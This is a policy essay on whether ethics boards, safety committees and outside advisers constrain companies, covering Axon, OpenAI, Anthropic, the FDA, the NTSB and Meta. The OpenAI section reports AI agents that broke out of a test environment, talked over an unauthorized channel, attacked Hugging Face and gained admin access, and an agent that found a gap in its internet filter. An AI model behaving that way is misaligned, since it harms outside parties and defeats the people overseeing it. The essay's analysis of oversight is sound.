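Critics say companies use ethics boards to make their existing decisions look responsible. Cortnie Abercrombie, founder of the nonprofit AI Truth, told WIRED that companies can use such panels for "virtue signaling". MIT Technology Review said Google's council was meant to help the company's public image.

Several facts about Axon support the charge. Axon gave up little by making its 2019 promise, since Smith already thought the technology was not ready. In the 2022 announcement, as reproduced by Police Magazine, Axon pointed to the board's work on police drones while overriding the board's vote. In 2025 Smith used the earlier pause as a reason to trust Axon with face recognition, citing the company's "reputation and practice of pausing when appropriate".

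The charge fits Project ION less well. Axon brought the idea to the board a year before the vote, when it could have kept quiet, and agreed to a public report that might embarrass it. The members then voted against the idea and most resigned, so they gave Axon very little protection from criticism. The successor council is more open to suspicion, because Smith cites its insights without publishing them.

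Defenders of Axon's board can point out that it examined products that no regulator was examining. No federal agency has to approve a new police technology for its effect on civil liberties before a company sells it. Hardly anyone outside Axon could have studied ION in 2021. The social media tool probably also supports their case, if the members are right about why Axon withdrew it.

Face recognition is a weaker example, because lawmakers were already acting. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using it in May 2019, and Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, were close to doing the same. California's legislature was considering a ban on face recognition in police body cameras when Axon made its promise, according to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*. The legislature passed a three-year ban that fall. Axon would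 have lost part of its market whatever its board had advised, though its promise also covered states that passed no such law.

Wael Abd-Almageed, a computer scientist who resigned from the board, told WIRED that such boards can no longer be merely advisory and that a company should not develop a product its board has rejected. Smith had defended the board's advisory role during the drone dispute. He wrote that the board was meant to bring in people who were skeptical of the police, and that if it could govern the company, Axon would have to add more members who favored the police. Companies are probably more willing to appoint critics whom they can overrule. Smith also said that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone. If three of the eight opponents had been replaced by people who shared the chiefs' view, the board would have approved the pilot.

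## Does formal power over a lab's decisions solve the problem?

Giving advisers binding power is an obvious remedy when a company can ignore their advice, and it can change what a lab does. Since 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has been able to delay a model's release, and its chair has testified that it formally asked for a delay twice. But a body with legal power still depends on the company for information, and it can lose if staff and investors would rather leave than accept its decision. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back five days later.

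### Designing a board

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, came out seven months before Altman's dismissal. It sets out five choices an AI company has to make about such a board: what its duties are, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it gets.

The board could advise the directors on strategy, hear from whistleblowers, check how the company manages risk or review individual models before release. Of these duties, reviewing models affects deployment most directly. But an extra review can backfire, because other teams may test a model less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch what they miss.

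An internal board consists of employees. They know whom to ask and how the company really works, but senior managers can disband the board, and its members have little protection if they become unpopular. An external board is a separate legal body with a contract, which makes it more independent, but it sees only public information and what the company chooses to share. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, is external. Meta pays into a trust several years ahead, and the trust funds a separate company that hires the members, so Meta cannot respond to an unwelcome decision by cutting next year's budget.

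Whoever picks a board's members can also weaken it slowly. Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it chooses its own future members, and that nobody should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision. They also warn that seemingly minor rules can keep a board from acting. A board that needs nearly everyone present to vote will often fail to act, and one that meets only when the company calls a meeting cannot respond to an emergency.

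### Arguments over a binding vote

Schuett and colleagues expect boards with binding power to be more effective, and think granting that power makes a company's commitment to safety more credible. An advisory board needs managers who want to listen. Axon's board lost its influence when managers stopped listening, but a binding vote would still have counted. Binding power can also help a cautious manager, who can tell impatient investors that the decision isn't the company's to make.

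Even a binding decision does not physically stop a release. An external board's power comes from a contract, so a company that ignores the board usually risks only a claim for breach. Suppose the contract sets a penalty of $20 million and releasing a model a month early is worth $200 million. The company could release the model early, pay the penalty and still be $180 million ahead. A court can sometimes order a company to keep its promise, but the board would have to obtain that order before the release.

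Few companies will agree to such a contract. In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board with binding power that Schuett and colleagues knew of, and its power covered content decisions. Those decisions put little money at risk, since one post is worth almost nothing to Meta, but a lab may have spent billions of dollars on the model it wants to release.

A company might accept a compromise in which its directors can override the advisory board, but only by a majority at least as large as the advisory board's. Axon's advisory board voted eight to four against the Taser drone, so under this rule Axon's directors would have needed a two-thirds majority to go ahead.

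A board with a veto can also make mistakes. It might hold back a model that hospitals need for finding flaws in their software, and its members would suffer little of the resulting harm. Schuett and colleagues therefore say that a powerful board needs oversight too, perhaps from one central body that watches the boards of several companies.

A company may also tell a board less if the board has a veto. Schuett and colleagues describe how a company can keep any board uninformed by withholding facts, sending them late or burying them in long documents. A veto gives managers more reason to do this. If a safety manager has a worrying but ambiguous test result, telling an advisory board poses little risk to the schedule, because the company can hear the advice and carry on. Telling a board with a veto might delay the release by a month. The manager may therefore run more tests before mentioning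 the result, and the release may happen before the board hears about it.

A company's incentive to inform the board depends on whether a model needs the board's approval before release. If the company can release the model unless the board objects, it benefits from staying silent. If it must wait for approval, withholding information delays the release, so managers have good reason to answer questions quickly. The White House's regulatory reviewers have this advantage over agencies. A board with clearance power may therefore learn more than an advisory board, at least about the things it thinks to ask.

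### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had nearly complete legal control of the company, and investors could not vote directors out. On November 17 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. The staff also had money at stake, because a planned share sale would have let them sell some of their stock at a valuation of about $86 billion.

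Altman came back after the staff protests, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. No court ruling or statute had limited their power. But the lab would have been worth very little if all its researchers had moved to Microsoft, so the directors could not enforce their decision without destroying most of what they controlled.

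A law firm that later reviewed the dispute for OpenAI blamed a breakdown of trust and found that the directors had not acted over product safety. Although the dispute was not about holding back a model, it still bears on whether companies tell powerful boards what they need to know. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched in November 2022. Toner has an interest in defending the dismissal, but her complaint fits other testimony. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had thought about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. Bloomberg Government reported that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman did not always tell the truth.

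The directors might have done better if they had prepared more. They gave the staff almost no explanation, and employees who had seen detailed evidence might have been less willing to leave. A safety board could also benefit from the staff's power. If researchers thought that managers had recklessly overridden the board, they could threaten to leave to support it, much as Google's employees helped end its council. But the board would have to convince them first, and that would be harder if a delay reduced the value of their stock.

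### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI announced its present committee in May 2024 as an advisory body that would make recommendations to the full board, with Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024 the board turned it into an oversight committee without him. OpenAI named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the only director who had voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

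Before the committee considers a major model, staff test it, and the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company, judges how risky it is and whether its safeguards are good enough. The group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who brief the committee on the results. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee can then delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved".

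At the Musk trial in May 2026, Kolter testified about how the committee had used this power. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he said, as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's change of corporate structure. He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also ended up delaying the model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

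This is the best public evidence that a formal safety body has constrained a lab's releases. Kolter was under oath, though he was describing his own committee's record. The delays caused by requests for data suggest that OpenAI usually waits for the committee before releasing a model, which would give managers a reason to keep the committee informed. The effect of the two formal requests is harder to judge, because nobody has said publicly which models they concerned, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI fixed in the meantime. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI takes the committee seriously, or that the committee asked for delays that caused the company little trouble.

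### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a public mission but can also issue ordinary shares. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. They agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). These concern safety decisions most directly:

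- The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit. It has a contractual right of approval over the company's safety and security actions, and can require it to reduce a risk or halt a release.
- When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only its mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
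- Kolter stays off the company's board but may attend all its meetings and see the information it gets about safety decisions, according to SecurityWeek.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, must not serve on the company's board, as Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and publish a report on its mission every year.

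Two state attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks these conditions, whereas Axon could break its promises to its board without penalty. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance, so it would struggle to abolish the committee quietly.

The committee's exact power is still unclear, because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what counts as a safety and security matter. The scope of that power matters because a model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents took part. The agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorized channel since May. On June 27 OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test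 that was under way, but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A power to halt releases would not have changed that decision, though a right to approve all safety and security actions might have if someone had told the committee. It is not publicly known whether anyone did.

The committee may also lack the people to investigate for itself. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. When the group wrote in September, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Someone on both boards has to judge a delay as a safety overseer and also as a director of a business that the delay would cost money. The October 2025 conditions require such directors to put the mission first, but their reasons for a decision are hard to check.

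On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. This may have met the condition about a second separate director, provided he stays off the company's board. He is unlikely to be a lenient reviewer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophically losing control of AI within three years at 15%, and wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behavior and results they can verify, which is hard while the committee's decisions are secret.

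### Who paused training in 2026?

OpenAI has not said who ordered either of its training pauses. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published on August 18, 2026, says that "we" paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The post does not mention the board or the safety committee.

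The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an AI agent in training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and then, in its own words, "decided to pause" all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company told reporters it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Training resumed on October 1.

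Managers most likely made both decisions, perhaps after talking to the committee. They control the computers and could act within hours, while the committee's members have other jobs. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so the members were probably following events closely by August, but that doesn't mean they ordered a pause.

There is also no sign that the government ordered them. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in early August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September, Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI its own strong reasons to stop, because the agents had also gained administrator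 access to some of its internal systems.

A written rule may have mattered more than any board. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios reported that the company slowed Astra under this policy. A rule written in advance can help a cautious employee, who only has to show that the model has reached the threshold, not argue that the threshold should be respected. But OpenAI wrote the policy and can change it. It also had not specified safeguards for the Critical level in advance, so it was working them out while Astra was in development.

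OpenAI also has a legally enforceable policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the framework. But Not For Private Gain points out that the framework omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. This is a further argument against relying on binding commitments, because lawyers who know that a regulator can enforce a promise have good reason to narrow it. The better response is to have someone other than the company decide what the promise must contain, as the attorneys general did when they negotiated the committee's powers.

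### Reviews inside the company

Since August, OpenAI employees have had clearer instructions about when to stop a model. An automated monitor checks for trouble such as unauthorized access or data theft, and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the safety, security and research teams cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the training run or test immediately, Fortune (2026) reported. They do not have to persuade a board first. If this rule had applied in July and the monitor had been running, staff would probably have stopped the attack on Hugging Face much sooner. OpenAI has acknowledged that it was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning on the tests involved.

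OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, that a lab should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release. It had also built a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

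The extra review before staff use fills a gap left by power over releases. But reviewers can approve an unsafe run if the document they rely on is wrong. OpenAI had a safety case for the run that reached the internet on September 20. The company admitted that this safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A reviewer with a veto who read that would have had no obvious reason to block the run.

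Reviewers therefore need people who can test such assumptions. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). In November the company let in assessors from four outside groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot program appears much more restrictive.

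### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic lets an outside body, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. Fortune described the arrangement in October 2026, after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

The trustees cannot block a model's release themselves. If they thought a release was reckless, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. The model might already be released by then. The trust is better suited to changing a company's general direction, though directors who want to keep their seats may consider the trustees' views without being told to.

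Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of those directors. They keep this control unless fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote them to demand faster releases. But the arrangement also strengthens the founders in any dispute with the trust, and some of them run the company the trust is supposed to watch.

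The trust's power has no end date, but it can change. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it expected the trustees to agree to most amendments, but it let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule applies after the listing and the founders' special share counts toward it, the founders could block an amendment but not pass one alone. With a threshold of 75%, for example, they would need another 24.9% of the total vote, or about half of the votes they do not control. The trust would then be fairly safe from outside investors acting alone, but less safe if the founders and large investors both wanted to weaken it.

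The trust has never faced a test like OpenAI's in 2023. If directors it had elected dismissed Anthropic's chief executive, the trustees would have a strong legal position, as OpenAI's directors did. But staff could still threaten to follow him, and investors could refuse to put in more money.

### Has anyone blocked a release?

Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have permanently blocked a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos from public use in 2026, but nothing public suggests that the trust made it do so.

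Permanent blocks may be a poor measure of a committee's effectiveness. Developers can retrain a model or add safeguards, so a reviewer who finds a serious fault will usually ask for a delay until they fix it. A strict and effective committee might therefore never block anything permanently, much as the White House's regulatory reviewers formally return very few drafts.

Secrecy makes a clean record, one with no publicly known blocks, even harder to interpret. Suppose a committee reviews 20 models, has a one-in-five chance of blocking each, and announces every block. The chance of a clean record is 0.8 to the 20th power, or about 1%, so a clean record would be good evidence that the committee was more lenient than that. But if only one block in ten became public, the chance would be 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67%. A committee that blocked one model in 50 and announced every block would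 have the same chance, so outsiders couldn't use a clean record to tell the two committees apart.

OpenAI's committee has tended toward secrecy. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. Six months later, the public learned of its two formal requests because Musk had sued and Kolter had to testify. Anthropic's trustees have never had to give similar testimony, so the lack of a known case is even weaker evidence of how they have acted.

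The lack of public reports that either body has permanently stopped a leading model is still some evidence against the strongest claims made for these bodies. If either had stopped one that its company badly wanted to sell, employees, investors and customers would probably have noticed, and someone would have talked. A two-week delay is much easier to hide, because outsiders seldom know the original release date. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose in its first annual report when and how the committee had delayed or halted a release. Even without naming the models, OpenAI could publish the planned and actual release dates and what it changed in between.

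## How often is non-binding advice followed?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little about the safety advice they receive for outsiders to work out how often they follow it. Some older advisory bodies work in public, and researchers, journalists or the bodies themselves have counted how often their recommendations were followed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted in line with 88% of its advisers' votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. Meta has shown that it carried out about a third of its Oversight Board's policy advice, fully or in part. These figures measure agreement, which doesn't show that the advice constrained the recipient, who might have done the same thing without it.

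### Votes on new drugs

The FDA must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. For some drugs, the FDA first consults an advisory committee, an independent panel of mostly doctors and scientists. The members discuss the evidence, nearly always in public. They usually vote on a question such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

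Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, went through the minutes of 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and checked whether the FDA had done what the majority voted for. They checked a year after each vote and again on November 30, 2022. For new drugs, they found:

| Committee's vote | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
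|---|---|---|
| Approve | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Do not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| All votes | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

Both counts leave out ties, and the later one also leaves out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced.

By 2022 the FDA had approved a third of the drugs its advisers voted against, yet its overall agreement rate had risen slightly. The change in how often the FDA overrode negative votes is hard to see in the overall rate because 147 of the 207 votes (71%) were in favor. The FDA agreed with 97% of the favorable votes and 67% of the negative ones, or about 88% overall (0.71 × 97% + 0.29 × 67%). If it had approved every drug regardless of the votes, it would have overridden every "no" and still agreed with its advisers 71% of the time. That figure would have been 95% with a committee that favored 95% of the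 drugs.

Many of the FDA's 20 approvals after a "no" were not really overrulings. The approvals came a median of 700 days after the vote, and new trial results may have arrived in the meantime. The FDA approved only eight of the 66 within a year. But it seldom asked the committee to look at the new results, so nobody knows how many members would have changed their minds. The FDA more clearly overruled its advisers on the drugs selinexor and olaparib. They voted to wait for trial results, and the FDA approved both drugs before the results came in.

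An earlier study seems to contradict the later one. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), by Zhang and colleagues, covered 376 votes on drugs and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA disagreed with 22% of them and was stricter than its advisers in three-quarters of those cases. In the later study's final count, the FDA was more lenient than its advisers in 20 of 25 disagreements over new drugs.

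The length of follow-up explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues stopped counting after a year. At one year in Daval and colleagues' data, 22 of the 30 disagreements (73%) were drugs that the committee had favored but the FDA had not yet approved. Later approvals turned disagreements over "yes" votes into agreements, and agreements with "no" votes into disagreements. A third count, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that the FDA's actions matched 75 of 88 recommendations (85%).

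Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for why the FDA and its advisers agree so often: the advisers persuade the FDA, they correctly predict what it was going to do, or the FDA arranges the meeting to get the answer it wants. Advisers and officials also read the same trial results, so they would often agree even if officials never looked at the vote. A better test of whether votes constrain the FDA would use the assessments its staff publish before a meeting. If the FDA sided with a committee that had voted against the staff's assessment, the vote probably made a difference.

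The FDA also decides when to consult its advisory committees, so it can keep its agreement rate high by not asking when it expects a "no". *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had first gone to a committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. In 2021 the vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the FDA authorized it without consulting the committee again. By December 2025 the FDA had also convened ad hoc panels with "apparent intellectual conflicts of interest", according to a researcher quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025).

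### Ten votes against an Alzheimer's drug

The FDA's approval of aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is the best-known case of the agency overruling its advisers. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because the drug seemed to be failing. When it analyzed the full data, it found that patients on a high dose had declined somewhat more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020, 10 of the 11 advisory committee members voted against the drug, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*.

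The FDA approved the drug seven months later. Officials relied on evidence that it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and thought that clearing the protein was reasonably likely to help patients. They could say that the committee had voted on a different question, whether the trials had shown a benefit. But they could also have called the committee back to consider the new question.

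Several members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, who said it "might be the worst approval decision that the FDA has made". Kesselheim also co-wrote the 2023 study, so its criticism of the FDA comes partly from someone whose advice the agency had rejected.

Aducanumab is one of the 207 decisions in that study, so it lowers the agreement rate by about half a percentage point. The rate gives it the same weight as a decision on a new blood pressure pill. The committee's vote may still have had some effect outside the FDA. In 2022 Medicare, which insures most older Americans, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. Medicare had its own doubts about the evidence, but the public vote made those doubts easier to defend.

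### Accident investigators who cannot regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents on railroads, roads, waterways and pipelines. It sends recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and operators, but it cannot write a safety regulation or ground an airline. It has made more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

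The NTSB itself grades the responses to its recommendations. Its staff review what the recipient has done, and the board members approve a classification such as "closed, acceptable". AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* reported that the NTSB put its success rate at almost 82% when it had made about 12,100 recommendations. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable that year and 12 closed as unacceptable, a rate of 90%. The NTSB's website gives lower totals for the same year, 67 and nine, a rate of 88%.

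The 2025 rates leave out recommendations that are still open. Suppose an agency receives 100 recommendations, carries out 40, refuses five and keeps the other 55 under consideration. Its rate on closed recommendations is 40 out of 45, or 89%, though it has done less than half of what the investigators asked. Something similar happened in 2025, when agencies in the Transportation Department and the Coast Guard completed 36 recommendations but ended the year with 197 open recommendations for which the NTSB judged their responses unacceptable.

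The road safety regulator had 62 of the 197, the Federal Aviation Administration 60 and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) 38. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), an article on Trains.com, reports that a journalism center found the FRA had acted on only five of 81 safety recommendations.

Federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt an NTSB recommendation in full, adopt part of it or refuse, and to give reasons for a refusal. The 197 open cases show the limits of this comply-or-explain duty, since the department can answer on time and still leave a recommendation open for years.

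The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reports that agencies eventually adopt most aviation recommendations, but that hundreds wait for years while officials debate the costs. The NTSB can recommend a change without showing that it is worth the money, but a regulator usually has to show that it is, and may also have to get the rule past White House reviewers. An agency may therefore have good reason to refuse a recommendation it has considered seriously.

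Recipients act faster when a fix is small and specific. In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard, because a missing lock ring had let part of the tail controls separate. The NTSB recommended clearer maintenance instructions, and De Havilland Canada rewrote its manual to tell mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repair or take apart that part. But the NTSB did not close the recommendations until April 2026.

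Disasters also speed up the response to advice. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In March the NTSB issued urgent recommendations on helicopter traffic there, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them at once. But the FAA had already restricted helicopters near the airport within days of the crash, so the advice may mainly have made a temporary change permanent. The NTSB made 50 recommendations when it finished the investigation a year later. In July 2026 its chairwoman complained that serious gaps remained (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

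Some changes never appear in the acceptance rate, because operators make them before the NTSB recommends anything. A Boston streetcar ran a double-red signal and derailed in October 2024, and investigators could not tell why because it had no cameras. They explained the benefits of cameras to the transit authority, which began installing them on all its streetcars the following April. The NTSB counted 356 such "safety actions" in 2025. Some of the operators would surely have acted after an accident even without the NTSB.

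### Meta's binding rulings and its optional advice

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on whether particular posts stay up, but its policy recommendations are not binding. Meta must respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days. In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals, issued 65 decisions and made 48 recommendations.

Meta has kept its promise to obey the rulings, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. Its record on the recommendations is more mixed. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives this breakdown for August 18, 2025, which covers 315 of the 317 recommendations it had made since 2021:

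| Status | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public evidence that Meta did all of it | 60 | 19% |
| Public evidence that Meta did part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without public evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left it out of its reply or changed its meaning | 26 | 8% |

Meta has demonstrably followed 19% of the advice in full and 34% at least in part. The Board and Meta both report higher figures, and both benefit from a high number. The Board's headline figure was 74%, which includes work in progress and work that Meta only says it does. In its five-year report, the Board went further and wrote that Meta "has implemented 75%". Meta's own figure, in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), is 80% of 326 recommendations, but this covers those it has promised to implement or to explore "the feasibility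 of implementing".

Meta and the Oversight Board can define implementation very differently, as one recommendation shows. After Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to track posts, the Board wanted former CrowdTangle users to get access to the replacement within three weeks of applying. The Board would count the advice as implemented once Meta supplied a list of those users and showed that at least 75% had got access in time. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, and then marked the recommendation as partly implemented and complete.

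Some of the Board's advice changed Meta's decisions. Meta had been removing Iranian protesters' posts containing a slogan that can mean either "death to" or "down with" Ayatollah Khamenei. The Board said the protesters meant it as political rhetoric, and Meta reversed its policy. The number of Instagram posts with the slogan then rose by 29% across the same accounts, pages and groups. This is good evidence that the advice constrained Meta, since Meta changed an existing policy after receiving it.

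Meta made its largest recent policy change without waiting for the Oversight Board's advice. In January 2025, it ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April, after the new rules had taken effect, the Board criticized the changes and made 17 recommendations about them, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

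The rulings' binding force may explain only part of the gap between full compliance with rulings and 34% compliance with advice, because advice can be harder to carry out. A moderator can restore a post in seconds, while a new policy may need software, training and money in dozens of countries. Meta might well have obeyed most of the rulings even if they had been optional. It also seems to accept the arrangement, since in May 2026 it committed to funding the Board through 2028 (Reuters, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*, 2026).

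### A police force's data ethics committee

West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, England, has taken its data and AI projects to an ethics committee since 2019. The elected commissioner who oversees the force set up the committee, and either the commissioner or the chief constable decides whether a project goes ahead. The committee has no budget or powers. It meets every three months, records its recommendations on each project, and publishes its minutes. It reviews projects at every stage, from early ideas to tools ready for officers to use.

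Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, interviewed 26 people and studied the committee's records. They concluded that such a committee can make police AI more valid and responsible and help the police understand the ethical and scientific problems. But they thought this depended on conditions including a clear role, visible support from the chief constable and commissioner, and officers who explain how they would use a tool.

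This kind of evidence shows how advice can reach a project, but it cannot be compared with the FDA's 88%. Marion Oswald, the lead author, has chaired the committee from the start, so she knows it well but is partly judging her own work. Oswald (2023) had already argued, in a letter about the government's plans for AI regulation, that reviewers need to be part of the process of developing or buying a system.

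### Conditions that go with agreement

Agencies agree with their advisers most often when the advice comes before the decision. The FDA's advisers vote while a drug is still off the market, so the agency can follow a "no" vote by keeping it off. The NTSB, by contrast, usually asks a regulator to start something new after an accident. White House czars also found it easier to block a plan than to get a department to start one.

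Organizations with a duty to reply to advice tend to reply, but it is less clear that they are more likely to act on it. Meta and the Transportation Department both have to reply, and neither has acted on much of the advice. The duty is still useful because it creates a record, without which nobody could have counted the 197 unacceptable responses or the 26 recommendations that Meta left out of its replies or reworded.

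We cannot tell from these cases whether publication helps, because all four bodies publish much of their advice. Axon's ethics board also published reports, and the company still overrode its vote on armed drones. Special expertise does not predict agreement very well. NTSB engineers can recover data from wrecked flight recorders that few laboratories in the world could read, while the FDA has plenty of scientists of its own, yet the FDA agrees with its advisers more often than the railroad regulator agrees with the NTSB.

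Decision-makers seem to follow advice more often when their advisers agree with one another. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed with its advisory committees more often when the committee's vote was close. A large majority may be more persuasive, but close votes also tend to concern difficult drugs, where officials would be more likely to disagree with any adviser.

These are all correlations. An organization that already respects its advisers is more likely to consult them early and promise them a reply, so its good record may come from that respect rather than from the procedure. The four bodies also differ in subject, cost and who counts how often advice is followed, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of any one feature.

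### How an AI release differs

The same advice is likely to have less effect on an AI lab than on the FDA. An FDA committee advises a regulator that earns nothing from selling the drug, and the company that makes it cannot sell it while the debate continues. A lab's safety advisers usually advise the company that will profit from the release, and that company can go ahead before they finish their report.

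Drug advisers also have better evidence than AI advisers do. They usually see trials that test one drug against one disease, using measures the company and the FDA discussed beforehand. People use a leading AI model for thousands of purposes, and testers invent many of their tests as they go, so a company can more easily dispute a warning. AI advisers also have less time. The FDA took a median of 74 days to approve a drug after a favorable vote, whereas OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after announcing it.

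Accident investigators have wreckage to examine and a legal right to collect evidence, but someone who advises against releasing a model is predicting an accident, often using only what the company chose to share. If the company waits and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the advice prevented an accident.

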